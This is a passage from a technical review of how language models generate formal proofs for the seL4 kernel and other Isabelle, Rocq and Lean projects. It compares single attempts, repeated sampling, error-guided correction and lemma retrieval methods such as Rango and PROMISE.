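
| Group | First attempt | Second chance, no message | Second chance with error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 41.7% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| P2 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
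| P3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 10.5% | 10.5% | 18.4% |

On one-line proofs, most of the improvement came from trying again. Isabelle's error message itself added only 3.6 points there and 1.9 on P2, which consists of two lemmas. It did not help fix any proofs in P3. Zhang, Lu and Duan expected this, because a longer proof may need several rounds of correction. The message describes the point where the script failed, and after the model repairs that line, the next one may also be wrong.

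### Small models trained on seL4

GPT-4 was a general model with no special preparation. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on statements and complete proofs from seL4. Each model then had one attempt at each of 1,077 other seL4 lemmas, always choosing the most probable next word. The researchers loaded the theorems each proof needed into Isabelle so that correct references to them would work, but the prompt contained only a short instruction and the lemma's statement.

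Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B from 26 proved lemmas to 74, and Llama-3-8B from 39 to 88, or 8.2 percent of the test set. Errors accumulating over many steps can't explain so low a figure. If single-step proofs are as common in the test set as in the whole collection, roughly 450 test lemmas need only one step. Even if all 88 successes were among these, Llama-3-8B would have proved only about a fifth of them.

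Lin and colleagues blame the low score on the shortage of training data and the procedural style of the proofs, which hides the proof states. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment tests neither. The models were also very small, and they had never been shown most of the facts they needed when writing a proof. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence about whether the single attempt was the obstacle.

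The same training helped slightly on a different task, the one Lin and colleagues built FVEL for. The system translates a C program into Isabelle, and the model has to write both the statement that the program is correct and the proof, using Isabelle's error messages to make corrections. On 1,000 problems from a software verification competition, Llama-3-8B solved 69 before fine-tuning and 81 after. UAutomizer, a conventional verifier that uses no language model, solved 374. More than half of the fine-tuned model's failures came from a faulty statement, which better proving would not fix.

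### A file system whose proof states the model could see

Qin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, tested models on FSCQ, a file system with a Rocq proof that it behaves correctly even if the computer crashes. At best, a model proved 38 percent of the sampled theorems. A paper by He and colleagues cites this result alongside *Selene* as evidence that models struggle to generate complete proofs, but the models in the FSCQ study did not write complete proofs in one attempt.

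GPT-4o, which achieved the 38 percent, proposed up to eight tactics at a time. Rocq ran them, and the search continued from the resulting state that the model's probabilities ranked highest, for at most 128 queries per theorem. The prompt contained definitions, statements and proof steps from the current file and the files it imports. It also included the human proofs of a random half of FSCQ's theorems as hints. Qin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a tenth of the other half. GPT-4 had far less help in *Selene*, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

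Success still depended heavily on the length of the human proof. The models proved over 57 percent of the theorems whose human proofs have fewer than 64 tokens, which make up about 60 percent of FSCQ. Since the overall success rate was 38 percent, they must have proved only about a tenth of the rest. No model proved a theorem whose human proof has more than 512 tokens. Most failed searches ended because they had no promising states left to try, and only a few because they ran out of queries.

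GPT-4o was given every proof state and still did worse on longer proofs, so lack of access to the states cannot be the only reason models fail on long proofs. The model may have been too weak at choosing single steps, or the longer theorems may have been harder in ways that length only partly reflects. The study didn't test the same model single-shot on the same theorems, so it doesn't show how much access to the states helped.

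### Stronger models on `cap_swap_valid_objs`

He and colleagues gave the lemma about swapping two capabilities to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with web search off so that the models could not look up the human proof. Both models reasoned for about a minute. They identified the lemma as coming from seL4 and chose some of the right tactics, but used `wp` incorrectly and named lemmas that He and colleagues report do not exist in the library. Their written reasoning was often wrong about what `wp` and the lemma `set_cap_valid_objs` do. He and colleagues sent back the error messages for several rounds, but Isabelle rejected the new proofs too. In *Selene*, GPT-4 had also failed mainly by using unknown names and tactics that did not do what the proof needed.

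The only lemma that He and colleagues name as nonexistent is `hoare_seq_ext`. But the human proof about `unbind_notification` uses it twice, so it did exist in the version of seL4 used for *Selene*. If the developers have since renamed or removed it, the models reproduced an outdated name rather than inventing one. A single attempt fails either way, but the model would have needed to read the current files to correct an outdated name, because better reasoning would not have been enough.

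He and colleagues picked this one lemma to show why their own system was needed, and newer models have overtaken both models they tried. By October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) were using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Agents don't work in a single attempt, though, so their success doesn't show how well the newest models would do without tools.

More recent single-shot results exist only for models small enough to run on a few graphics processors. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from 12 Rocq projects. Each prompt included everything before the theorem in its file. Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Llama 3.3 proved 8, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1, and the other three models proved none. No model proved any of the 23 theorems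 whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

Many of these failures had little to do with reasoning. Ryan and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, and 98 of the 100 answers from Qwen 3.5 reached that limit before they were complete. Another 93 answers, from DeepSeek, failed because of syntax errors. The test confirms that models of this size struggle to get a whole proof accepted on the first try, but a higher token limit alone might have changed the ranking.

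### Learning to predict the proof states

The statement, the script and the project together determine the proof states, so a model that had learned how the tactics behave could work them out as it writes instead of getting them from Isabelle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in their 2026 system, AutoReal, which they trained on proof steps with explanations. Another copy of the same base model had written the explanations with access to the real states. The aim was to avoid repeated queries to Isabelle, which are slow in a project of this size.

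The training raised the number of invariant lemmas proved from 6 to 57 out of 105, with the relevant premises in the prompt and up to 256 attempts at each lemma. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not train a second model on the same scripts without the explanations, so the gain may come from learning seL4's lemma names and common proof patterns, which the bare scripts also contain.

The successful proofs also gave the model little to keep track of. The 341 accepted proofs contain 670 steps, about two each, including the closing `done`. The explanations can also be vague. In one training example, the explanation for unfolding a definition is that this simplifies the goal without changing its logical meaning, which is true of almost any unfolding and leaves out what the new goal is. A more direct test would have the model write down the state it expects after each step, so that the researchers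 could compare it with the one Isabelle reports.

Declarative proofs come closer to this, because they state intermediate results that Isabelle checks. In *Selene*, GPT-4 proved 4 of the 38 declarative lemmas at the first attempt but none of the 59 procedural ones of similar length. Zhang, Lu and Duan suggest that stating the intermediate goals made the reasoning easier. Four successes are weak evidence, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Even in this style, the model has to choose all the intermediate results before Isabelle checks any of them.

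## Repeated sampling and where it levels off

A single attempt can fail because of one bad guess, and another attempt at the same lemma may guess better.

For most questions, drawing many answers means having to pick the right one, often by taking the most frequent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this can backfire, because if the model's most frequent answer is wrong, extra samples only make that answer more certain to be picked. The paper lists checking by a proof assistant among the few exceptions. Isabelle rejects every wrong proof, so extra attempts can never lower the score, and they can run in parallel.

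### The mathematics of pass@k

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a particular theorem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p differs from theorem to theorem, the expected *coverage*, the share of theorems with at least one accepted proof after k attempts, is

coverage(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where E is the average over theorems. Researchers estimate this quantity when they report pass@k.

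The obvious estimate for a theorem is to draw n attempts, count the c successes, and use c/n in place of p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that the result is consistently too low, and uses this formula instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 126/252, which gives an estimate of 50 percent. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If n equals k, the formula gives 1 for a theorem with any success and 0 otherwise, so simply counting the proved theorems is also unbiased.

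Coverage depends heavily on how p varies across theorems. If every theorem in a project has p = 0.1, 20 attempts at each prove about 88 percent of them. If half have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.1, but 20 attempts at each prove only 49 percent, and no number of attempts can prove more than 50 percent. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average p, coverage is highest when all theorems have the same p. As k grows, coverage approaches the share of theorems with p above 0.

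Coverage can also flatten when no theorem is impossible. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across theorems, the average chance of failure after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so each doubling of k only roughly halves the number of unproved theorems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of pattern in models solving 128 mathematics problems. The chance of failing on any one problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate fell much more slowly because some problems had very small p.

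### AutoReal

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest sampling experiment on seL4 with their system, AutoReal. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it further on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps with explanations. They left out all steps from the theorems they planned to test.

The seL4 repository sorts its proofs into ten categories and lists important theory files for each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues took the first file on each list and tested every theorem in it, 660 in total. (For one category, the listed files contained no theorems, so they substituted another.) The prompt for each theorem included the definitions and lemmas that the human proof uses, so the model had to find the proof but didn't have to search for premises. For `lec_ex_cap_to`, for example, the prompt included the definition of a kernel function that looks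 up several capabilities and a general lemma about functions that work through a list.

The model had up to 256 attempts at each theorem and proved 341 of them, or 51.67 percent.

| Category | What its proofs concern | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `capDL-api` | Kernel operations in capDL, a model used to reason about setting up a system | 89 of 123 | 72% |
| `access-control` | Access control | 47 of 84 | 56% |
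| `bisim` | Equivalence with a simpler kernel that keeps programs apart | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| `invariant-abstract` | Invariants of the abstract specification | 57 of 105 | 54% |
| `refine` | The executable specification | 26 of 55 | 47% |
| `infoflow` | Confidentiality | 101 of 233 | 43% |
| `crefine` | The C code | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| `asmrefine`, `drefine`, `sep-capDL` | Other refinement and capDL proofs | 3 of 5 | 60% |

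More than half of the theorems come from two files, those for `infoflow` and `capDL-api`, so the overall rate depends a good deal on which files were chosen. The rate also cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's 27 percent in *Selene*, which used different lemmas and prompts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested what the training and the premises contributed on the 105 invariant theorems. Every version had a limit of 256 attempts.

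| | Without premises in the prompt | With premises |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 6 |
| Trained model | 24 | 57 |

The original model proved one theorem in up to 26,880 attempts. Giving it the premises helped little, presumably because it could not use them effectively. With the premises in its prompt, the trained model proved 33 more theorems, which it had failed to prove in hundreds of attempts without them.

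### The shape of the curve

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report success rates for smaller numbers of attempts, for seL4 and for 451 theorems from three cryptography projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs.

| Attempts per theorem | seL4 | Cryptography projects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.12% (245 theorems) | 36.36% (164) |
| 64 | 46.36% (306) | 51.00% (230) |
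| 128 | 50.00% (330) | 52.55% (237) |
| 256 | 51.67% (341) | 53.88% (243) |

If every seL4 theorem had the same probability p of being proved in one attempt, the result for 5 attempts would imply that p is about 8.9 percent, and 64 attempts would prove more than 99 percent of the theorems. In fact, 64 attempts proved 46 percent, so p must vary widely between theorems and must be close to zero for many of them.

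Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance saturates early, with only marginal gains beyond 64 attempts. That fits the cryptography projects better than seL4. On seL4, going from 5 attempts to 64 proved 61 more theorems, or about 17 per doubling, and going from 64 to 128 proved another 24. Gains clearly slowed only in the last doubling, from 128 to 256, which proved 11 more. That doubling required up to 128 extra attempts at each of the 330 theorems still unproved, or as many as 42,240 attempts in total.

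If checking a proof took a minute, the last doubling would have needed about 700 hours of checking, or 64 hours for each new theorem. The checking needs no human attention, so it may be worthwhile if the alternative is to use an expert's time, which is expensive. But a project with thousands of unproved lemmas probably has better uses for the computers.

The curve is much weaker evidence of what would happen after 256 attempts. Three groups of theorems reproduce the seL4 figures to within half a percentage point: 36 percent that the model always proves, 16 percent with p = 1.5 percent, and 48 percent that it can never prove. On these assumptions, coverage stops at 52 percent. But if the theorems in the largest group instead have p = 1 in 50,000, the curve up to 256 attempts hardly changes, and 250,000 attempts would prove more than 99 percent of all the theorems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k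 Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) makes the general point that results from n attempts per theorem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, which do not determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many theorems the test includes. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the remaining theorems are impossible for the model. The difference hardly matters in practice here, since 250,000 attempts at each theorem in the largest group would add up to about 80 million attempts.

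Missing premises probably don't explain this plateau, because the prompts contained the premises of the human proofs. The lemma `sameFor_reads_equiv_f_g`, from the confidentiality proofs, shows what else can go wrong. The model produced both a correct proof and a wrong one. The correct proof first unfolds the main definitions, then simplifies while preventing Isabelle from splitting every "if" into cases, and leaves the rest to an automatic tactic. The wrong one uses many of the same facts but never unfolds the definition of `reads_equiv_f_g`, the lemma's main assumption. It also allows the splitting, then applies a rule that has little to do with the goal. Sampling works well for a lemma like this because a different early choice can lead to a proof, but it fails when the model almost never makes the right choice.

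### Thirty attempts with an unchanged prompt

Ahn and colleagues tested repeated sampling more directly while preparing a comparison for their own system. The code for *Selene* was not public, so they rebuilt its single-shot method and ran it with a model the same size as AutoReal's but not trained on seL4. They tested it on 223 seL4 lemmas and raised the number of attempts from 5 to 30. The last column shows what 30 attempts would have achieved if every lemma at a level had the same p.

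| Level | Lemmas | 5 attempts | 30 attempts | 30 attempts, if p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (easiest) | 100 | 30% | 40% | 88% |
| P2 | 100 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| P3 | 23 | 8.7% | 13.0% | 42% |

The increase on P3 amounts to a single lemma. Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gains to the prompt, which stays the same on every attempt. Suppose a proof needs a lemma that the prompt doesn't mention, and the model recalls its name correctly once in 500 attempts. Even if the model gets everything else right, it has only a 6 percent chance of succeeding in 30 attempts. Adding the name to the prompt would solve the problem.

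Repeated attempts share the same prompt and model, and therefore the same low probability of success, p. In published records of repeated sampling, Bay and Yearick found almost no tendency for one failure to make the next more likely.

The test may understate how much repeated sampling can help. Ahn and colleagues used a *temperature* of 0.5 for the five-attempt runs. This setting controls how random the model's output is, and a higher value might have produced more varied proofs. They also tried 30 attempts with only one small model. A few retries take little compute and are clearly worthwhile. With the stronger GPT-4.1, going from one attempt to five raised the success rate from 46 to 54 percent on P1 and from 15 to 23 percent on P2, though the single attempt used a temperature of 0, so both the temperature and the number of attempts changed.

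### The same pattern in mathematics

Researchers have sampled far more heavily in mathematics, where proofs are quicker to check and most premises come from a standard library. Their results show that the value of sampling depends greatly on how difficult the problems are. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) collects results on FATE, a set of algebra problems in Lean with three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean, proved 25.3 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 62.7 percent with 64. On the middle level it went from 0.4 to 3.0 percent, and on the hardest it proved nothing even with 64 attempts.

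Scores on easy benchmarks also level off, but because few unsolved problems remain. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports solving 89.8 percent of miniF2F, a set of 244 school and olympiad problems, with 32 attempts per problem and 93.03 percent with 2,048. That is about eight more problems solved with 64 times as many attempts. At the other extreme, *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports that in one run, a small Lean model given 16 attempts at each of 4,028 lemmas of the kind found in Lean's mathematics library proved 13.

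Stronger models can run into the same limit. Requena and colleagues gave several general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 20 independent attempts at each of 100 Putnam problems, and each model proved only about 5 percent. The models did far better in a loop that returned Lean's error messages and kept notes on earlier failures. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7 percent of the full benchmark with search tools and up to 50 rounds in such a loop.

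### Spending the same attempts on corrections

If independent attempts level off because p never changes, an attempt that uses information from an earlier failure might do better. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) compared independent sampling with correction on 660 Putnam problems. They trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to correct its failed proofs using Lean's error messages, and a second model chose whether to correct an earlier proof or start afresh. As a control, they trained another copy on a larger number of finished proofs, without corrections, and sampled from it independently. Each new proof and each correction counts toward the total number of attempts.

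| Method | 64 proofs per problem | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, independent attempts | 32 solved | 38 | 41 |
| Trained on more proofs, independent attempts | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Trained to correct errors, guided search | 63 | 82 | 110 |

Kimina-Prover, a smaller model, solved 10 problems with 64 independent attempts and still only 10 with 256. Li and colleagues explain that independent attempts all come from one fixed distribution, so a proof the model is very unlikely to write stays unlikely. A correction instead starts from a failed proof and its errors, which changes what the model is likely to write next.

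By their analysis, correcting a failed proof is better than starting again only if the correction is more likely to succeed than a new attempt. Their miniF2F results are consistent with this. On 26 problems that the original Goedel model had needed 5 to 64 attempts to solve, independent attempts solved 20 and repeated correction of a single proof solved 16. On the 38 hardest problems, independent attempts solved 4, repeated correction solved 5, and guided search, which mixes the two, solved 10.

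Other experiments favour mixing independent sampling with correction. In *Prover Agent* (2025), independent sampling levelled off at around 80 attempts. Correcting the most promising of the first 50 or 100 attempts raised the success rate above that plateau, but 100 rounds of correction after only one or ten attempts did worse than sampling alone. *OProver* (2026) fixed the total number of attempts and varied how many rounds of correction each proof received. On Putnam problems, the hardest benchmark, about eight rounds worked best, and more rounds left too few independent starting points.

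Real projects show a similar effect, at least in Lean. Liu, Yu and He (2026) observed in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* that a single model often repeats similar errors across its samples. On theorems from seven Lean projects, most of them mathematical, pooling attempts from a general model and a Lean specialist worked better than using either model alone. This suggests that some failures come from the model rather than the prompt. But in one project the pool stopped improving at 50 percent after about 16 attempts. Their full system, which also corrected the more promising proofs, beat the average of the two models at 32 attempts by 12.8 points while making 21.9 percent fewer model calls.

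### Sampling one step at a time

Sampling can take fewer tries when the proof assistant runs each tactic before the model writes the next. Suppose a proof needs five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.2. By the qⁿ formula, only about one complete proof in 3,125 is correct. If the proof assistant could confirm a correct step as soon as the model proposed it, about five tries per step would be enough, or 25 in total. But it checks only whether a tactic runs, and a tactic can run without helping to finish the proof, so the number of tries needed lies somewhere between these figures.

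Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, measured how trying more tactics at each proof state affected a proof search on 1,990 Lean theorems. The search proved 7.1 percent of the theorems with one candidate tactic per state, 20.9 percent with three, 29.9 percent with five and 34.8 percent with eight. Each extra candidate can combine with every choice at later steps, so a small increase per state adds many possible proofs. These gains also shrank as candidates were added, even though the search tried only eight per state at most.

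Letting a second model repair rejected tactics from their error messages added between 2.3 and 4.1 points but took longer. The search proved 33.5 percent of the theorems in an average of 192 seconds with five candidates and one repair each, and 34.8 percent in 201 seconds with eight candidates and no repairs. Extra candidates were therefore about as useful as error messages for roughly the same computing time. The search used Lean's response in both cases, because it continued only from tactics that had run successfully.

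## Retrieving lemmas and similar proofs

A model given a fixed prompt has to recall the project's lemmas from training, no matter how many attempts it makes. Retrieval adds the lemmas and finished proofs that a search program ranks highest for the current goal to the prompt. Ahn and colleagues argue that common forms of retrieval are shallow because searching by textual similarity can find related lemmas but still miss the pattern of reasoning the proof needs.

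### How the search ranks candidates

Word-overlap methods count the words that a goal and a lemma share. In a proof project these are mostly names such as `valid_objs`, and sharing a rare name is a better sign than sharing a common one. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) therefore gives a name t in a lemma d the weight

weight(t, d) = (number of times t occurs in d) × log(N / number of lemmas that contain t),

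where N is the number of lemmas in the project. Suppose that out of 1,000 lemmas, 100 mention `valid_objs` and 5 mention `cap_swap`. With natural logarithms, one mention of `valid_objs` weighs 2.3 and one mention of `cap_swap` weighs 5.3. *BM25* follows the same idea, but each repetition of a name adds less than the one before, and a correction for length stops long texts from winning just because they contain more words.

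Neither method can match a goal with a lemma that expresses the same idea in different names, but embeddings can, at least in principle. A neural network turns the goal and each lemma into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search program picks the lemmas whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the goal's. Researchers can adapt the network to proofs by training it on pairs of a goal and a premise that a person used to prove it, so that the two embeddings end up close together.

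Search programs also differ in what they return. Some return premises, which give the model facts and exact names to use. Others return finished proofs of other theorems, which give it a pattern to follow, or only the fragment of such a proof that starts from a similar intermediate goal.

### From LeanDojo to Rango

Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, combined premise retrieval with step-by-step search in Lean. They extracted 98,734 theorems from Lean's mathematics library and trained an embedding network to find premises for the current proof state. The network's top ten suggestions included 38.4 percent of the premises used in the human-written proof step, compared with 17.2 percent for BM25. Their prover, ReProver, proved 51.2 percent of the test theorems. A version without retrieval proved nearly as many, 47.6 percent, because it could still use premises whose names it had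 learned in training.

Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues (2024), in *Rango*, added finished proofs. Rango works in Rocq and searches again before every tactic, with the current proof state as the query. For each earlier proof P in the project, it compares the current state s with every state sᵢ that occurs in P and keeps the best match:

relevance(P) = the largest value of BM25(s, sᵢ) over all states sᵢ in P.

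A second search uses TF-IDF to pick lemma statements. Thompson and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to use the retrieved material and write the next tactic. If Rocq rejects the tactic, Rango restarts the proof, and it keeps trying for up to ten minutes.

To train and test Rango, Thompson and colleagues collected CoqStoq, a set of 196,929 theorems from 2,226 public Rocq projects. Rango proved 32.0 percent of the 10,396 test theorems, which came from 12 projects held back from training. More than half of these theorems belong to CompCert, a verified C compiler, and Rango proved 32.5 percent of those. Thompson and colleagues also trained versions of Rango without some of the retrieved material and tested them on a random sample of 500 test theorems.

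| Version of Rango | Proved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 150 |
| Without lemma statements | 145 |
| Without finished proofs | 102 |
| Without either | 93 |

Finished proofs mattered much more than lemma statements, perhaps partly because a proof also contains the names of the lemmas it uses. These results count against a strong reading of Ahn and colleagues' claim, because both of Rango's searches compare only names, yet together they raised the number of proved theorems by 61 percent.

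Thompson and colleagues did almost as well without any search. A version that gave the model only the lines just before the theorem in its file proved 31.3 percent of the full test set. This fits Xin and colleagues' experiment, in which nearby lemmas helped Gemini 3 Pro a lot. Alternating between the versions with and without search gave 33.5 percent, so searching the rest of the project added a little. When Thompson and colleagues replaced BM25's word counts with embeddings from CodeBERT, a general network for program text that they had not trained for this purpose, success fell to 22.0 percent.

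### Where retrieval falls short

Retrieval of this kind has at least five separate weaknesses, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Two statements can look alike and need different proofs. In *RocqStar*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2025) checked this on all 1.86 million pairs of 1,927 theorems from a Rocq project about memory models. They measured the similarity of two statements with BM25, which scores word overlap, and the distance between two proofs by counting the tactics one would have to insert, delete or change to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. The correlation was −0.154, so similar statements tend to have closer proofs, but statement similarity accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in proof distance. This may understate how useful word overlap is for retrieval, because most of the pairs are largely unrelated and a search program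 uses only the best few matches.

Kozyrev and colleagues then trained an embedding network to predict from two statements how similar their proofs would be. For each of 300 theorems, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the seven best matches from the same file and allowed 12 attempts. On theorems with human proofs of five to eight tactics, the success rate was 28 percent when matches were chosen by word overlap and 36 percent when the trained network chose them. The gains were smaller on shorter proofs (58 to 61 percent) and longer ones (16 to 21 percent), and repeated runs typically varied by about four or five points. Kozyrev and colleagues suggest that word overlap is usually good enough for short proofs, while long ones rarely have a similar proof to find. An agent that could also look things up for itself proved only two fewer theorems out of 50 when it used word overlap instead of the network.

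Similarity between problems may better predict similarity between their proofs in narrower fields. In Euclidean geometry, *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (2025) reports that a trained predictor could find problems with very similar proofs by comparing only the structure of the problems.

A second weakness is that similarity search can return a lemma without the definitions it depends on. For example, retrieving `set_cap_valid_objs` gives the model the fact that writing a suitable capability preserves `valid_objs`, but not the definition of `valid_objs`. The proof of `cap_swap_valid_objs` doesn't need that definition because it never unfolds it. But a proof about one of the conditions inside `valid_objs` might need definitions several levels deeper, whose names don't appear in the goal. Thompson and colleagues found that Rango and two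 older tools all did worse in files that depend on a hundred or more others, although such files may also be harder for other reasons.

The query can also become outdated as the goal changes. The statement of `cap_swap_valid_objs` mentions `cap_swap`, but the first tactic replaces that name with its definition, and the rest of the proof is about `set_cap`, the operation that writes a single capability. A word search based on the original statement favours lemmas about `cap_swap` over the useful one about `set_cap`. Rango avoids this problem by searching at every step. In one CompCert proof, it reused the opening of a proof from another file and later retrieved a different proof that showed how to finish. Thompson and colleagues did not test a version that searches only once. However, the version that used only the preceding lines kept the same context throughout each proof and did almost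 as well, so a fixed query may do little harm when the useful material is nearby.

A retrieved lemma may also be out of scope, since a proof can use only what comes before it in its own file or in imported files. In Yang and colleagues' data, this rule reduces the number of candidate premises from 130,262 to an average of 33,160. Applying it before the search raised the share of needed premises that appeared in BM25's top ten suggestions from 11.9 to 17.2 percent. This problem is the easiest of the five to fix, because software can determine which names are available. The method from He and colleagues fixes it after Isabelle rejects a step, by replacing the step's premises with similar ones that are in scope.

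Finally, a new module may have no similar proofs to retrieve. He et al. point out that this is often the case when seL4's developers add a module such as SysInit, and they warn that poor matches can make the model's proofs worse. Yang et al. made a harder test in which every proof needs a premise that no training proof uses. On this test, ReProver's success rate fell from 51.2 to 26.3 percent, and without retrieval it fell from 47.6 to 23.2 percent. Retrieval still gave a small advantage but made up very little of the loss.

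### PROMISE

Ahn and colleagues designed PROMISE to overcome several of these weaknesses on seL4. They argue that proof engineers mostly reuse short patterns of reasoning, so a search should compare the goals that arise in the middle of proofs. They built an index of 72,749 intermediate goals by replaying existing proofs one command at a time and storing each goal with the remaining commands in its proof.

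When PROMISE works on a new lemma, it parses the current goal with Isabelle, computes an embedding of the result, and finds the 30 stored goals with the highest score

s_struct = (1 − d) + α · min(m, c_max) + β · ℓ.

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, m is the number of constants (names of defined functions and properties) that the goals share, c_max is a cap on that number, and ℓ measures the overlap of their words. The weights α and β are fixed. PROMISE then ranks the 30 goals again by

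s_rerank = 0.55 · s_struct + 0.35 · s_goal + 0.10 · s_const,

where s_goal compares the current goal with the statement at the start of the retrieved proof, and s_const measures the overlap of constants and other distinctive symbols. It keeps the best eight. Ahn and colleagues give an example from the search for a proof of `lookup_cap_and_slot_valid_fault`:

| Retrieved lemma | s_struct | s_goal | s_const | s_rerank | Rank before | Rank after |
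|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not_empty_lc` | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 3 | 14 |
| `get_ipc_buffer_words` | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 8 | 3 |

The second lemma moves ahead of the first because its starting statement is much closer to the current goal. Shared words and names count in both formulas, so this structural search differs from a keyword search only in degree.

PROMISE removes the lemma names from the retrieved proofs before showing them to the model, which leaves templates such as "simplify, then apply `wpsimp` with a suitable lemma" (`wpsimp` combines `wp` and `simp`). A separate search collects names that could fill the gaps, using the names in the goal, lemmas with similar spelling and the results of Isabelle's own search command. It also checks with Isabelle that the proposed definitions are in scope.

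For each state, the model proposes about a dozen short continuations, and Isabelle runs those that pass some basic checks. PROMISE keeps the six best resulting states and continues from them, up to a depth of 10 to 12 steps. Searches that keep a fixed number of states in this way are called *beam searches*. The score of a state is

s_beam = −k + 0.25 · Δ − 0.01 · L + b,

where k is the number of goals left, Δ is how many fewer goals there are than before the step, L is the length of the proof so far, and b is a small bonus for tactics that PROMISE has seldom used. For example, a step that reduces three goals to one in a proof of length 2 scores −1 + 0.5 − 0.02 = −0.52 before the bonus. Retrieval starts afresh at every state, so the query keeps up with the goal.

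Ahn and colleagues tested PROMISE on the 223 seL4 lemmas from their sampling experiment (100 at P1, 100 at P2 and 23 at P3) and compared it with the single-shot method from *Selene* and with Rango. The table shows how many lemmas each method proved.

| Model and level | *Selene*, 1 attempt | *Selene*, 5 attempts | Rango | PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P1 | 22 | 30 | 57 | 77 |
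| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P2 | 2 | 2 | 21 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, P1 | 34 | 42 | 35 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, P2 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1, P1 | 46 | 54 | 47 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1, P2 | 15 | 23 | 35 | 33 |

### The showcase lemma and its twin

Ahn and colleagues illustrate why structure matters with the lemma `akernel_invs`, which means roughly that a call to the kernel preserves the invariants and leaves the current thread running or idle. Rango retrieved a proof with a case split followed by a complicated sequence of tactics, and the model ran out of attempts while imitating it. PROMISE retrieved the lemma `akernel_invs_det_ext` and succeeded.

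The two statements are identical except for a type annotation, which is `(unit,unit)` in the target and `(unit,det_ext)` in the retrieved lemma. Their proofs are the same:

```
unfolding call_kernel_def
by (wpsimp wp: activate_invs simp: active_from_running)
```

Any search that compares statements, even a plain word search, should rank such a close match near the top. The example therefore shows that finding a near-duplicate helps, but it is little evidence that comparing structure helped.

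Rango may have missed the twin because it had fewer proofs to search. In Thompson and colleagues' design, Rango uses only proofs from earlier in the file or from the file's dependencies. Ahn and colleagues say PROMISE excludes the target lemma by name, but they don't mention excluding proofs that come after it. If the twin comes later in the project, a person proving `akernel_invs` for the first time would not have had it to copy.

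Near-duplicate theorems are common in formal libraries. Yang and colleagues warn that people often write blocks of similar theorems with identical proofs, so a model can prove seemingly difficult test theorems by copying the proofs of their neighbours. This saves an engineer some work, but only when the lemma has a near-duplicate, and Ahn and colleagues do not report how many of their 223 lemmas have one.

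### Baselines, components and models

Ahn and colleagues rebuilt Rango for Isabelle, as they had rebuilt the method from *Selene*. The original Rango depends on a model trained to use retrieved proofs, whereas the rebuilt version ran on the same general models as PROMISE. Oddly, it proved fewer P1 lemmas with GPT-4.1 than with the much smaller Qwen model, and fewer than GPT-4.1 proved in five single-shot attempts.

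Besides its retrieval, PROMISE differs from the baselines in using beam search and checked names. When the model's suggestions are poor, it also adds candidate steps built from retrieved names and standard tactic patterns. Ahn and colleagues did not test PROMISE with each of these parts removed in turn, so their results can't show how much structural retrieval contributed. The added steps may help explain why success depended so little on the model. The number of attempts is less likely to explain the lead over *Selene*. PROMISE made about 30 queries per lemma, but 30 single-shot attempts with Qwen still fell far short of its results.

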